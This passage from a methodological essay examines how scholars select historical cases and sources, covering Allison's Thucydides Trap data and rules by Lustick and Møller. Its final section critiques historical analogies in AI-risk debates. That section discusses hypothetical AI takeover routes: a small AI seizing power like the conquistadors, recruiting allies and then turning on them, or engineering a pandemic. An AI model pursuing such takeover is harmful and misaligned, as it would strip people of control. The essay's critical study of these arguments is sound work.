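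Some of the cases Allison left out would support his argument. Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866 looks like a rising power displacing a ruling one in Germany, but the case file mentions it only as background to the war of 1870. Still, 75% of the cases that came to mind first ended in war, compared with 50% of the next fourteen. That is suspicious because wars are easier to remember, although a gap of this size between such small groups could easily be chance.

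### How far the percentage moves

Twelve out of sixteen is 75%. If the sixteen were a random sample from some larger set of rivalries, a standard formula for small samples would give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 90%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for biased selection or miscoded cases. The next table applies the same formula to altered versions of the list.

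| Version of the list | Wars | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Without Japan and the United States | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| Without Germany since the 1990s | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55–93% |
| Counting Portugal's war of 1475–79 | 13 of 16 | 81% | 57–93% |
| Recoding 1914 and Japan in 1941 as wars with other causes | 10 of 16 | 63% | 39–82% |
| Adding the fourteen pending cases | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
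| Only the two cases since 1945 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–66% |

Hanania notes that if the method were sound, the published list would give more than 95% confidence that war is the more likely outcome. Removing one disputed war from the count changes the percentage of wars only slightly, but it can bring the confidence below 95%. If war and peace were equally likely, a list of sixteen cases would contain twelve or more wars about 4% of the time, just under the 5% threshold, but eleven or more about 11% of the time.

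Whether to recode a case depends on the question. A count of how often rising and ruling powers fight should include the war between Britain and Germany in 1914, whatever caused it. But Allison's "trap" is a claim that the shift in power *caused* the wars, so a test of that claim should not count a war that had another cause.

Allison answers the statistical objection in an appendix to his book, where he lists seven "straw men". One is that the data set is too small to support claims about laws. According to Hanania, Allison's reply begins "Agreed", and he says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not "create a data set for statisticians". That would be reasonable if he had not also written in the *Atlantic* that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". This is a statistical claim and needs the kind of support he says the list cannot give.

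In *Destined for War*, a review of Allison's book, Freedman (2017) recalls that Allison used similar words in 2004, when he wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not" on the current path. No attack came, but one failed forecast proves little, especially since Allison made it conditional on governments not acting. That condition also makes such forecasts hard to test.

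Even if coded correctly, the sixteen cases cannot show whether a rising power makes war more likely, because all of them involve one and none allows a comparison with great powers whose relative strength was stable. European great powers fought one another often between 1500 and 1815, and many pairs might have gone to war at some point whether or not one was rising.

Longer cases are also more likely to include a war. If a pair of states has a 2% chance of starting a war in any year, the chance of at least one war is 33% over twenty years and 78% over seventy-five, roughly the span of the entry on France and Britain. The Ottoman entry covers more than 170 years. The share of cases that ended in war, when calculated from such long periods, will exaggerate the risk over the next decade or two.

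### When the peaceful cases happened

Nine of the first ten rivalries on the list ended in war, compared with three of the last six and neither of the two since 1945. The estimated probability of war therefore depends more on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is, than on the coding of any one entry. The estimate is 75% using all sixteen cases and zero using only those since 1945.

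A war rate of zero is obviously too low. Even if the true rate were still 75%, two cases in a row would stay peaceful about one time in sixteen. Hanania's wider list, including the pending cases, has one war among seven rivalries since the mid-twentieth century. This is better evidence that the danger has fallen, although it depends on the same vague definitions.

There are also good reasons to expect a change. According to the case file, most historians credit fear of nuclear destruction with keeping the Cold War from becoming open war, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. Freedman thinks the Cold War is probably the most relevant precedent and sees little use in lessons from Portugal and Spain, whose monarchs, according to the same file, held back partly because the pope could excommunicate them. An average over five centuries gives the two cases equal weight.

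### Research on power transitions

Political scientists had studied power shifts and war long before Allison. A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958, arguing that war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order becomes nearly as powerful as the dominant state. Later researchers set this threshold at 80% of the dominant state's power. Levy writes that they still have not settled whether war is more likely before or after the challenger overtakes the dominant state.

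Britain's peaceful acceptance of American power is awkward for Allison but not for Organski's followers, who say that the United States was satisfied with the order Britain had built. They may be right, but Levy also reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure satisfaction. Without an agreed measure, it is tempting to call any challenger satisfied if it kept the peace.

J. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to the roundtable, defends the theory. He says research has consistently confirmed that rough equality between two states makes war more likely. Because power transitions among the strongest states are so rare, researchers have extended their tests to many less powerful states, which gives them the comparison that Allison lacks. These tests do not show that the risk of war between the two strongest states is 75%, or any other particular figure.

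Lebow reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a list of 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. He and Tompkins report that none was a war of power transition, and that rising and dominant powers hardly ever fight each other except in coalitions, more often attacking declining powers or weaker states. Lebow and Valentino (*Lost in transition*, 2009) add that power transitions are rare, usually peaceful and more often the result of wars than their cause. The case file has a possible example of a transition resulting from war, since Prussia became a united Germany through the war of 1870.

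Lebow's result also needs caution, because his list selects on the outcome and so cannot show how often transitions lead to war. His finding of no transition wars also depends on how he judged leaders' motives and which states he called dominant. Levy, for example, considers England's replacement of the Netherlands as the leading naval and commercial power a clear transition that involved several wars. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses the same data to reject balance-of-power, Marxist and rationalist theories as well, and concludes that states usually fought for standing. His own work emphasises that motive, so he may have had as much reason as Allison to read the cases in a particular way.

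### The claim in current politics

Hanania reports that Allison briefed National Security Council staff in 2017, and that officials who favoured a harder line on China took up the idea. Pekingnology's *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap* quotes China's leader as saying that no such trap exists, but that major countries might create one through repeated "strategic miscalculation". Lesley Kennedy, writing for History.com, dates this remark to Xi's 2015 visit to Seattle. When Xi met Donald Trump in Beijing in 2026, he asked whether the two countries could "transcend" the trap. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Allison visits China every quarter and has discussed ways of escaping the trap with Xi and his advisers.

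In *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Zhang (2026) object that the idea places responsibility on the established power. The list of cases supports neither side, because a count of wars does not show whether firmness or concessions would have prevented them.

Students and faculty at NYU have repeated the Harvard project because of rising tensions between the United States and China, using the same variables, method and literature as Allison's team. Repeating the work this way can reveal careless coding, but it cannot show whether other historians would have produced a different list of cases.

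## Rules for choosing sources and cases, tested on these disputes

Since 1996, political scientists have proposed several rules for choosing historians and cases more carefully. The earlier disputes are a convenient test of these rules because critics have already found many of the errors that a good rule should catch. They are also an easy test, since an error is much easier to spot once someone has pointed it out.

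### Lustick's four strategies

Lustick offered four ways to use the work of historians who disagree. A researcher can rely on one school of historians throughout and tell readers which one. She can work out why the historians differ and use that to decide whom to believe. She can build her account from points on which different schools agree. Or she can choose among the accounts and say which ones she set aside and why.

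Staying with one school would have stopped Van Evera from taking German aggression from Fischer and much of the race to mobilise from Albertini. But the rule gives little protection if the theorist picks the school after seeing its views. In the earlier invented example, four schools each supported a theory in all ten cases or in none, and a theorist who could choose among them after seeing their views had a 94% chance of ten confirmations. If she has to name her school first, the chance falls to 50%. Even then, ten confirmations are no stronger evidence than one, because the school's assumptions decided all ten together.

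Anyone explaining why historians differ has to separate the reasons a view became popular from the reasons to believe it. William Mulligan gave several reasons for Fischer's success, but only Fischer's evidence is a reason to believe him. A suspicious motive also does not make a historian wrong. Ritter could have read the documents correctly whatever he hoped to show about Hitler. Explaining why historians differ works best when the cause is that one of them saw records the others had not seen.

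Requiring accounts to agree removes much of the theorist's freedom to choose among them, but it also excludes much of the evidence. In the earlier example of ten cases with four independent accounts each, a theorist who accepted any supportive account found about 9.4 confirmations. If she uses a case only when at least three accounts agree, she keeps 6.25 cases on average, and half of them support her. If she requires all four to agree, she keeps an average of 1.25. For Home Rule, she could use the dates and the votes but could not assign Gladstone a motive. Agreement is also misleading when the accounts share a source, as many books on the Cuban missile crisis did.

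If scholars had to sort their sources openly, Barrington Moore would have needed a better reason for dismissing Tawney's critics than their conservatism, and Rosato would have had to explain why he left out Alan Milward. Open sorting does not settle every dispute. Lebow and Stein explained their choice of historians on Turkey in 1946, and Huth and Russett still rejected their conclusion, but readers could at least see what the two pairs disagreed about.

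### The Ulysses principle

Møller and Skaaning named their principle after Homer's Ulysses, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. They chose the name because they want researchers to commit themselves to criteria that limit which historians they can use. More than twenty years after Lustick's article, they thought scholars had still done little to specify how to sift a large body of historical writing.

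They were concerned with two biases. One was confirmation bias. The other was convenience sampling, which means using whatever is easiest to get, such as famous books, books in English or books that colleagues already cite. Their framework has three criteria:

- *Conceptual consistency.* The historian and the researcher should mean the same thing by a term. This limits the freedom to read a theory into someone else's vocabulary.
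- *Theoretical vantage point.* The researcher should consider what assumptions the source's author started from. This is aimed most directly at confirmation bias.
- *Updated evidence.* The researcher should avoid interpretations that later work has overturned. This helps most against convenience sampling, because old standard works are often the easiest to find.

*The Problem of History Revisited* uses feudalism to show the trouble with concepts. Scholars once thought ancient China had a feudal system much like medieval Europe's. Historians later decided that China had not been feudal, and some dropped the term for Europe too. "Balancing" poses a similar problem. If a researcher takes her cases from a historian who requires a balancing motive, she will find fewer of them than Levy and Thompson, who required only a coalition against the leading power.

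Møller's later version of the rules adds that researchers should give page references and prefer specific concepts to broad ones. "Signed an alliance against France" is much easier to check in a history book than "balanced". He also advises relying mainly on historians, because social scientists have often already selected the evidence to support a theory. Had Van Evera followed that rule, he would not have quoted Jervis on German motives as independent evidence.

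A preference for recent work would have helped in only some of these disputes. It would have counted against Moore, and after 1989 it would have steered readers away from the version of the missile crisis in *Thirteen Days*. It would not have helped Van Evera, since Fischer's work was fairly recent and widely respected in 1984. It could have done harm in Lieber's case, because Zuber's claims about the Schlieffen Plan were among the newest and most disputed. A better rule would be to prefer the newest work that other specialists have had time to answer.

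Møller (2022), in *The Problem of History*, summarized his advice as being up to date, specific and cautious. He warned that much of what people believe about the past comes from narratives written long afterwards. One example is the story that Qin burned its rivals' chronicles. Sima Qian wrote it down more than a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced Qin.

### What a reviewer can check

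Researchers have little incentive to follow rules that make their findings less tidy, so someone else has to check. Møller (2019), in *Feet of Clay?*, conceded that neither Lustick's strategies nor his own criteria would work for most journal reviewers, who do not know the historiography. He proposed four questions that they could answer anyway:

- Do the historical claims rest mainly on work by historians?
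- Is that work fairly recent?
- Does the author recognise that historians disagree and try to decide between them?
- Do specific claims have page references?

Møller intended a bad answer as a warning and as a reason to ask the author to defend the evidence, perhaps in an online appendix. One of his examples is a 2015 article by Alexander Salter, who argued that medieval Europe had "shareholder states", in which political authority came bundled with property rights. Salter cited six works as evidence for these states. Møller found only one general historian and one legal historian among their authors, with books from 1975 and 1983. Salter gave no page numbers for his historical claims and did not discuss disagreements among historians.

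In the other example, Salter and Andrew Young built on the German historian Otto Hintze's 1930 claim that assemblies with two chambers resisted absolute monarchs better than assemblies with three. Salter and Young did give page numbers, but they relied mainly on books first published between 1922 and 1975 to describe how the assemblies worked.

This example also shows a weakness in the preference for historians. A reviewer who simply counted historians would have marked down Thomas Ertman, the political scientist from whom Salter and Young took Hintze's argument. But Møller himself thinks Ertman corrected Hintze's mistake about Castile and probably classified European states better than Hintze had.

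Møller opposes the alternative of asking a historian to review the article, for two reasons. Historians value detail and many-sided explanations, so he expects them to be too hard on anyone who generalises. They also belong to different schools, so a Marxist historian might reject an article because it relies on a rival tradition, and the editor of a political science journal would probably not recognise the bias.

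These worries are reasonable, but in these disputes historians have been very good at finding errors. Schroeder noticed that neorealists had asserted a pattern without surveying the centuries it was meant to cover. Trachtenberg found that Moravcsik had attributed Macmillan's words to de Gaulle. A historian can check who spoke at a meeting without any sympathy for general theories. An editor could ask a historian to check only whether the sources are still respected and whether they support the sentences that cite them. Møller's objections are much weaker against this narrower task.

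Moravcsik's book and Lieber's article would probably have passed all four of Møller's questions, because both authors cited serious historical work and knew that historians disagreed. The questions are useful for identifying careless work, but a skilled advocate can satisfy them.

### Reading history forward

Even a well-chosen set of historians can mislead someone who reads them only to explain what happened later. In *Reading History Forward*, Møller (2020) argued that researchers who start from a known outcome tend to notice the events that led towards it and overlook the rest. They may also confuse the reasons for creating an institution with the reasons it lasted.

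His clearest example is the Ghent system of unemployment insurance, in which unions rather than the state administer the benefits. Studies of the period since 1960 found that countries with this system had more union members. Scholars then inferred that left-wing parties had created it before the Second World War. Rasmussen and Pontusson collected data going back to 1900 and found that the system began to increase membership only after 1945, because state subsidies grew. Social liberal parties had favoured the system, while social democrats usually preferred state-run insurance.

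Scholars of medieval parliaments made a similar mistake, and Møller includes his own earlier work in the criticism. Because later parliaments restrained kings, scholars defined parliaments as institutions that restrain kings and looked for an even balance of power that could have produced them. But rulers first summoned these assemblies when it suited them, to help them exercise power.

Social scientists also often repeat the claim that the first genuine parliament met in León in 1188. Townspeople attended, but there is no evidence that they had legal authority to represent their towns. Medieval historians now date the use of representatives with that authority at assemblies to the papacies of Innocent III and Honorius III, between 1198 and 1227.

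Møller recommends that researchers begin by reading widely in the historical literature without looking for support for a hypothesis, although this takes far longer than searching an index for "parliament" or "mobilisation". They should treat historians as a source of explanations as well as facts, then test those explanations on new evidence.

Someone who read forward from 1905 would find several crises that passed without a general war before July 1914, and might then give the cult of the offensive a smaller role in causing the war. Reading forward would have helped Waltz less, because even with an open mind he would still have been reading about a European system that nobody had conquered.

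Historians also interpret earlier events in light of what came later. Møller mentions the debate over whether Germany followed a "special path" to Nazism, which was nearly explicit in the quarrel between Fischer and Ritter. An open-minded reader of either man could easily adopt his hindsight.

### Going to the primary sources

Political scientists could depend less on historians by doing the historical work themselves. In *The Craft of International History*, Trachtenberg (2006) thinks most of the necessary skills are ordinary. He says a scholar can reach fairly solid conclusions about a major historical issue in three or four months of uninterrupted work.

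That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on one decisive case. At the same rate, Allison's sixteen rivalries would take between four and five and a half years, and Huth and Russett's 58 crises would take at least fourteen and a half. The estimate is too low for ancient and medieval cases, because the researcher may need to know dead languages and have years of practice in judging damaged or recopied texts. Møller therefore thinks that political scientists need historians for those periods.

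Archives also have a selection problem. Officials write down only some of what happens, only some of their papers survive, and a researcher opens only some of the surviving files and cites a fraction of what she reads. Darnton (2018) argues in *Archives and Inference* that political scientists rarely explain how the documents they cite relate to those they could have used.

His example is American entry into the Second World War. Trachtenberg and John Schuessler argue that President Roosevelt provoked Japan and Germany in 1941 to bring a reluctant public into the war. Dan Reiter argues that Roosevelt was trying to deter Japan and avoid clashes in the Atlantic, and that he stayed within the limits of public opinion. They disagree about the purpose of the oil embargo on Japan and about what Roosevelt told Churchill when they met off Newfoundland in August. Both sides cite archival documents,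 and Roosevelt left no diary or memoir that might settle the matter.

Historians' traditional answer to this problem is to try to read everything. Trachtenberg quotes Charles Gillispie, who remembered being trained in graduate school to "go look at the sources, all of them". Nobody fully manages this, but trying makes it harder to stop at the first convenient file. Political scientists usually search more narrowly because they are testing a particular claim. Darnton accepts this as long as they say what they did not look at and why.

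Primary sources would not have settled the argument over Turkey in 1946, since the Soviet archives were closed. Moravcsik preferred primary sources, but his auditors still reported errors.

### Studying every case

None of these rules addresses the choice of cases. Political scientists have a different approach for that, called large-N qualitative analysis (*N* is the number of cases). The researcher states what she thinks causes what and by which steps, decides which cases the claim covers, and examines every one of them closely for those steps. She then reports how many cases fit.

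Reiter had used this approach in 1995 to study pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because it expects an attack very soon. He examined 67 wars and found only three clear examples, one of which was the First World War. A general theory of war based on the race to mobilise in 1914 may therefore rest on a mechanism that operated there and almost nowhere else.

The method can also correct a dataset. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) covers nineteen attempts to use nuclear weapons to force another state to do something. The original coding counted ten as successes. After studying those ten, Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that none was a clear success for nuclear coercion, partly because some were really cases of deterrence.

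They may be right, but all of those decisions favoured their theory that nuclear coercion does not work. Matthew Kroenig has disputed their coding. Lebow and Stein, who also doubted the theory they were testing, had likewise removed most of the successes after studying cases closely. Such a result would be more convincing if it came from an independent coder who did not know which answer the researchers wanted.

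Even a complete list of cases can be too narrow. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland examined forty major crises and wars involving great powers between 1790 and 1991 and found that trade and investment had played a moderate or strong part in thirty. Since the list contains only crises and wars, we cannot tell from this figure how often leaders grew pessimistic about trade and no crisis or war followed. Deterrence research has the same gap, and rules for choosing historians will not remove a selection effect.

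Close study can also reveal how few cases support a finding from a large dataset. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries with weak institutions were much more likely to go to war when they were partway to democracy. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson pointed out that only six of about 2,500 observations combined weak institutions, a partial move to democracy and a war. All six came before the First World War, and most involved the Ottoman Empire.

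The main drawback is less depth on each case. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's 2022 book covers twenty revolutionary regimes but treats seven of them only briefly, in the concluding chapter. A few pages on a case leave little room to weigh historians' rival accounts, so a researcher who improves her case selection in this way may make her source selection worse.

### Language models as historical coders

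Much of the difficulty comes from the time it takes people to read. Language models can read thousands of documents quickly and in many languages, so researchers have less excuse for using only the books that are easiest to get. But someone has to check how well the models read.

Oberbichler and Petz (2025), in *Evaluating bias within an epistemological framework for AI-based research in the humanities*, set out tests for this from two projects. One uses newspapers from five European countries between 1850 and 1950. Language models have to find every article about a subject, such as the 1908 earthquake in Messina, and mark where it begins and ends, despite scanning errors. Older methods based on page layout either fell short of 70% accuracy or were too inflexible. Oberbichler and Petz do not report accuracy figures for the language models but describe how to check the models' output against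 answers prepared by people.

They would test whether a model does worse in languages other than English, whether the language of the instructions matters, and whether the model can recognise an event from the period without being given the background. They also want to compare its stated confidence with its results, because people can't tell which of an overconfident model's answers to check.

Such errors can easily look like historical findings. Suppose the British and Italian press each printed 1,000 articles about the earthquake in Italy, and a model finds 95% of the British articles and 75% of the Italian ones. A researcher who trusts the model will conclude that the Italian press paid about a fifth less attention to the earthquake than the British press did.

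A model can classify most articles correctly even when most of the articles it selects are irrelevant. If 2,000 of 100,000 articles are relevant, and a model finds 90% of those but also wrongly selects 5% of the others, it classifies about 95% of the articles correctly. But it selects 1,800 relevant articles and 4,900 irrelevant ones, so nearly three-quarters of the resulting collection is irrelevant.

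The other project uses Austrian court records from 1933 to 1938, when an authoritarian government prosecuted people for political and religious offences. Officials described defendants as morally corrupt, for example, or pointed out that they were Jewish or socialist. A model may repeat these labels as facts. A model trained to avoid offensive language may instead soften them, which removes the evidence of prejudice that the historian is looking for. Oberbichler and Petz want people to review the output for both problems.

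A model trained on books based on *Thirteen Days* could also repeat their mistake about Turkey when coding the missile crisis, and running it ten times would not produce ten independent codings. Its training data would also include how famous crises ended, whereas Huth and Russett wanted coders to judge a challenger's intentions without relying on the outcome. Removing the names and dates from a file on July 1914 would do little to disguise the crisis.

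### The rules against the errors

The next table applies five of the rules to one problem from each dispute, except the First World War, which has two. "Yes" means the rule would probably have prevented the problem or made it easy to find. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Problem | Explain which historians were set aside | Prefer recent historians | Give page references | Read the documents | Study every case |
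|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore kept Tawney's view of the English Civil War | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Waltz generalised from famous coalitions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Van Evera counted 1914 as support for a theory based on it | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Lieber relied on Zuber | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Two pairs of scholars read Turkey in 1946 differently | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
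| Moravcsik gave Macmillan's words to de Gaulle | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Allison left out peaceful rivalries | No | No | No | No | Partly |

Allison is marked "partly" in the last column because his team believed it had already included every case. The rule helps only if the definition of a case is clear enough for another researcher to produce the same list. The "yes" for page references in Moravcsik's row holds only when somebody checks them, which active citation would make quicker.

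### When the rules conflict

*The Problem of History Revisited* acknowledges that researchers will have to make trade-offs. An older book may define its terms as the researcher does, while the newest one has better evidence but addresses a different question. For example, a researcher counting alliances might find that an old diplomatic history dates every treaty, while a recent study of how diplomats thought hardly mentions them. She could reasonably take the dates from the old book and check the recent one for corrections.

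A book's age also matters more in some fields than in others. The text of a published treaty rarely changes, but the historian Chris Wickham, whom Møller quotes, wrote in 2005 that archaeological knowledge of early medieval Europe had grown at least tenfold in a couple of decades.

Reading with an open mind conflicts with committing to rules in advance. A researcher who fixes her definitions before reading may impose modern categories on the past, but if she reads widely first, she will know which historians support her when she chooses among them. Møller recommends exploring first and selecting systematically afterwards. It would be safer for her to explore one set of cases, write down the criteria, and then apply them to cases she has not yet read about.

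When rules conflict, a researcher can also regain the freedom to pick sources that favor her theory. Suppose that for each of ten cases, the newest book and the book with the best definitions are different, and each independently has an even chance of supporting the theory. If she follows whichever rule leads to a supportive book, she will average 7.5 confirmations instead of five, and she can defend every choice by citing a reasonable rule. To prevent this, she needs to rank the rules before she starts.

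### Whether the rules reduce bias

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these rules makes researchers' conclusions less biased. Lustick argued for his strategies, and Møller and Skaaning illustrated their criteria with published research. Such examples can show that a rule identifies bad work, but not whether researchers who follow it reach less biased conclusions than those who don't. Møller raises the possibility that his rules hinder more than they help.

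The comparison would not be very hard to make. An experimenter could give graduate students a theory to test, ten cases, and four histories of each case, two supporting the theory and two contradicting it. Half of the students would also receive the rules. A student who picks a supportive history in half the cases and chooses at random in the rest will find 7.5 confirmations on average. If the rules reduced this to six, the experiment would need about 16 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more in practice, because some students will be more biased than others.

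## Arguments about AI risk that rest on historical precedent

People who argue about the dangers of AI also choose historical cases, often with less care than the political scientists in these disputes. Many of their arguments are about whether superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could take control from humans. This has never happened, so writers on both sides use analogies such as the printing press, the Aztec empire or the Cold War.

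The same questions apply to each substitute. Which cases belong in the set, and did the writer count those in which nothing happened? Which historians did the writer rely on, and do other historians agree with them? Even if the history is right, does the pattern carry over to AI?

### Alarms that proved false

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. He thought such stories ignored the much greater benefits of most, perhaps all, new technologies. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, made a similar argument in a public debate that month, saying that Socrates had opposed writing, the Catholic Church had opposed printing, and people had once thought train passengers would not be able to breathe. When another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, objected that AI might design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered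 that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

Critics reply that these lists contain only technologies that turned out to be safe. People also warned, correctly, about airships and some pesticides. Someone choosing from a hundred past warnings could list five false ones whether 95 were false or only five. To estimate how often such warnings are wrong, LeCun would need a list that someone had compiled without knowing which ones were correct.

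Some of LeCun's examples are also hard to classify. He said the Church feared that printing would make it lose control of doctrine, and it did lose that control across much of northern Europe after Luther's followers flooded Germany with pamphlets. We call this a false alarm because we don't share the Church's aims. LeCun also mentioned an Ottoman ban on printing that supposedly hastened the empire's decline. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the story of the ban came largely from European writers and that little Ottoman evidence supported it.

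A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules. No disaster followed. The danger may have been small, or the rules may have worked, and we can't tell which from a list of false alarms. Deterrence researchers have the same difficulty when no attack occurs, since deterrence may have worked or the other side may never have planned to attack.

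The historical record is even less informative about human extinction. Nobody would be left to look back on a technology that had killed everyone, so people will always find that no past technology has done so, however close some came. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence.

A complete count might still favour LeCun, for example by showing that nine in ten serious warnings about new technologies were exaggerated. That would be a good reason to ask for more than a worried expert's word, but a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would still justify great caution.

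### Three conquests as precedents for takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) makes the best-known historical argument on the other side in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only moderately better technology and diplomacy, and that a takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think.

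He was answering a view he had heard from the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. As he summarised it, an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. Because the view is about a necessary condition, one good counterexample can refute it. Choosing successful conquests is therefore legitimate for this purpose, even though it selects on the outcome, but it would not be legitimate for estimating how likely a takeover is.

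Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked. He argued that three such conquerors from one small region and period could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures alongside a few successes. But he found Albuquerque by looking for a third success, and there were more failures than he allowed:

- Pedro de Alvarado tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534 and lost many of his people crossing the snowbound Andes.
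- Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier gone to Mexico to arrest Cortés, led some 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528. Only four of them are known to have reached Mexico.
- The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556.
- Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. This was the year in which Kokotajlo says he completed his plan.

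A general reader could easily miss such cases. Dyck (2024) notes in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention Alvarado's expedition only in passing. The case is also hard to code. Another Spaniard had already founded Quito when Alvarado arrived, and although Alvarado failed to conquer the region, other Spaniards succeeded.

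The three successes aren't independent either, because Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out. This supports Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered more than luck, but it also means Mexico and Peru are closer to one precedent than two.

### The historian behind the conquests

Kokotajlo wrote the original post from Wikipedia articles and said he was not a historian. Later, before reading William Prescott's 1840s histories of the two conquests, he published predictions about what he would find, most of them with probabilities, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. For example, he gave an 80% chance that he would conclude Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without disease. After reading the histories, he marked most of his predictions correct.

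Few of the political scientists in these disputes did anything as open. But Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and a commenter pointed out that the criteria were vague. He also tested the predictions against the work of a historian whose approach specialists have been trying to leave behind. According to Dyck, scholars have spent centuries asking the "misleading question" of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Recent historians put much more emphasis on the Indigenous peoples who fought alongside the Spaniards for their own reasons. Stefan Rinke, for example, treats the fall of the Aztec capital as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

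Kokotajlo's own figures support that reading. By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the winning side was not obviously much smaller than the losing one.

A commenter on the predictions recommended newer historians, especially Matthew Restall. Kokotajlo at first thought the recommended books more tendentious than Prescott, because they argued for a lesson while Prescott mainly told the story. This is the trap Lustick described, since a narrative that shares the reader's assumptions can seem to have none. Kokotajlo read three history books after writing the post and stood by his conclusion. He had reason to, because the newer historians explain the conquest differently but don't deny that Spaniards eventually ruled the allies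 who had helped them win.

What the precedent implies about AI depends on which explanation is right. Kokotajlo credited technology and what he called cunning, which he thought came from experience, though he offered cunning as a "non-expert guess". If he is right, the worry would be an AI with somewhat better weapons software and strategy. If local allies were decisive, the danger would come more from an AI that could recruit discontented groups and later turn on them.

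Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, thought disease was the main cause of the conquests. If so, the closest parallel would be an AI that engineered a pandemic. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without help from disease, and that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had seized the emperor. He added that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90%, the invaders' victory would still be equivalent to beating a region 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its strength could fall by far more than 90%. This seems right in general, but it fits the Inca empire, where an epidemic had killed the emperor and helped start a civil war, better than it fits Mexico.

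Kokotajlo wrote that his cases may be suggestive but do not "prove anything about AI". They do show that starting power is a poor guide to who ends up in charge, but they give very little evidence of how often a weaker party wins, because he did not count the attempts.

### A catalogue of thirteen risks

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is much broader. It describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical or natural precedents for each. For takeover alone, Miller cites Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. He also gives precedents for systems becoming too important to switch off, such as old software that runs power grids, and for institutions drifting from their founders' purposes, such as Harvard, which began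 as a college for training Puritan ministers.

Miller's stated aim is a modest one, to show that worries about superintelligence "track recurring failure modes in our world". A list of disasters can do that, because each entry shows that something of the kind has happened at least once, but it can't show how often such things happen. For example, a list of three successful conquests would look the same whether there had been six attempts or three hundred.

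A list of examples like the rabbits leaves out the introductions that failed, which ecologists have counted. In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rough rule that one in ten species introduced into the wild becomes established and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about one in a hundred overall. Later work on vertebrates moved between Europe and North America found that about half became established and about half of those spread, or closer to one in four. Miller's examples are true under either figure, but someone deciding whether to release an unfamiliar animal would want to know which one applied.

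Miller also cites Napoleon as a precedent for domination, but in Waltz's theory he is a standard example of the opposite, because a coalition defeated him. Miller mentions the coalition but treats its size as a sign of how hard Napoleon was to stop. That is fair, but a theory that counts both Napoleon's victories and his defeat as support is too easy to confirm. Miller later agreed with a reader that the article "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". He could have included Ethiopia's defeat of an Italian army in 1896, beside his entry on the European division of Africa, and Japan's rapid modernisation after American warships arrived in 1853.

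The article's list of references contains papers on AI safety but no work by a historian. Miller also says he wrote it with extensive help from AI. A language model asked for examples of small groups that seized power will readily produce famous ones, but will have much less to draw on for plots that failed early and left few records. In the conclusion, he writes that we are taking on roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed". The catalogue can't support this claim about what usually happens.

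### A proposal modelled on nuclear deterrence

Strategic proposals also depend on precedent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. The paper also uses the Thucydides Trap and the conquistadors as precedents.

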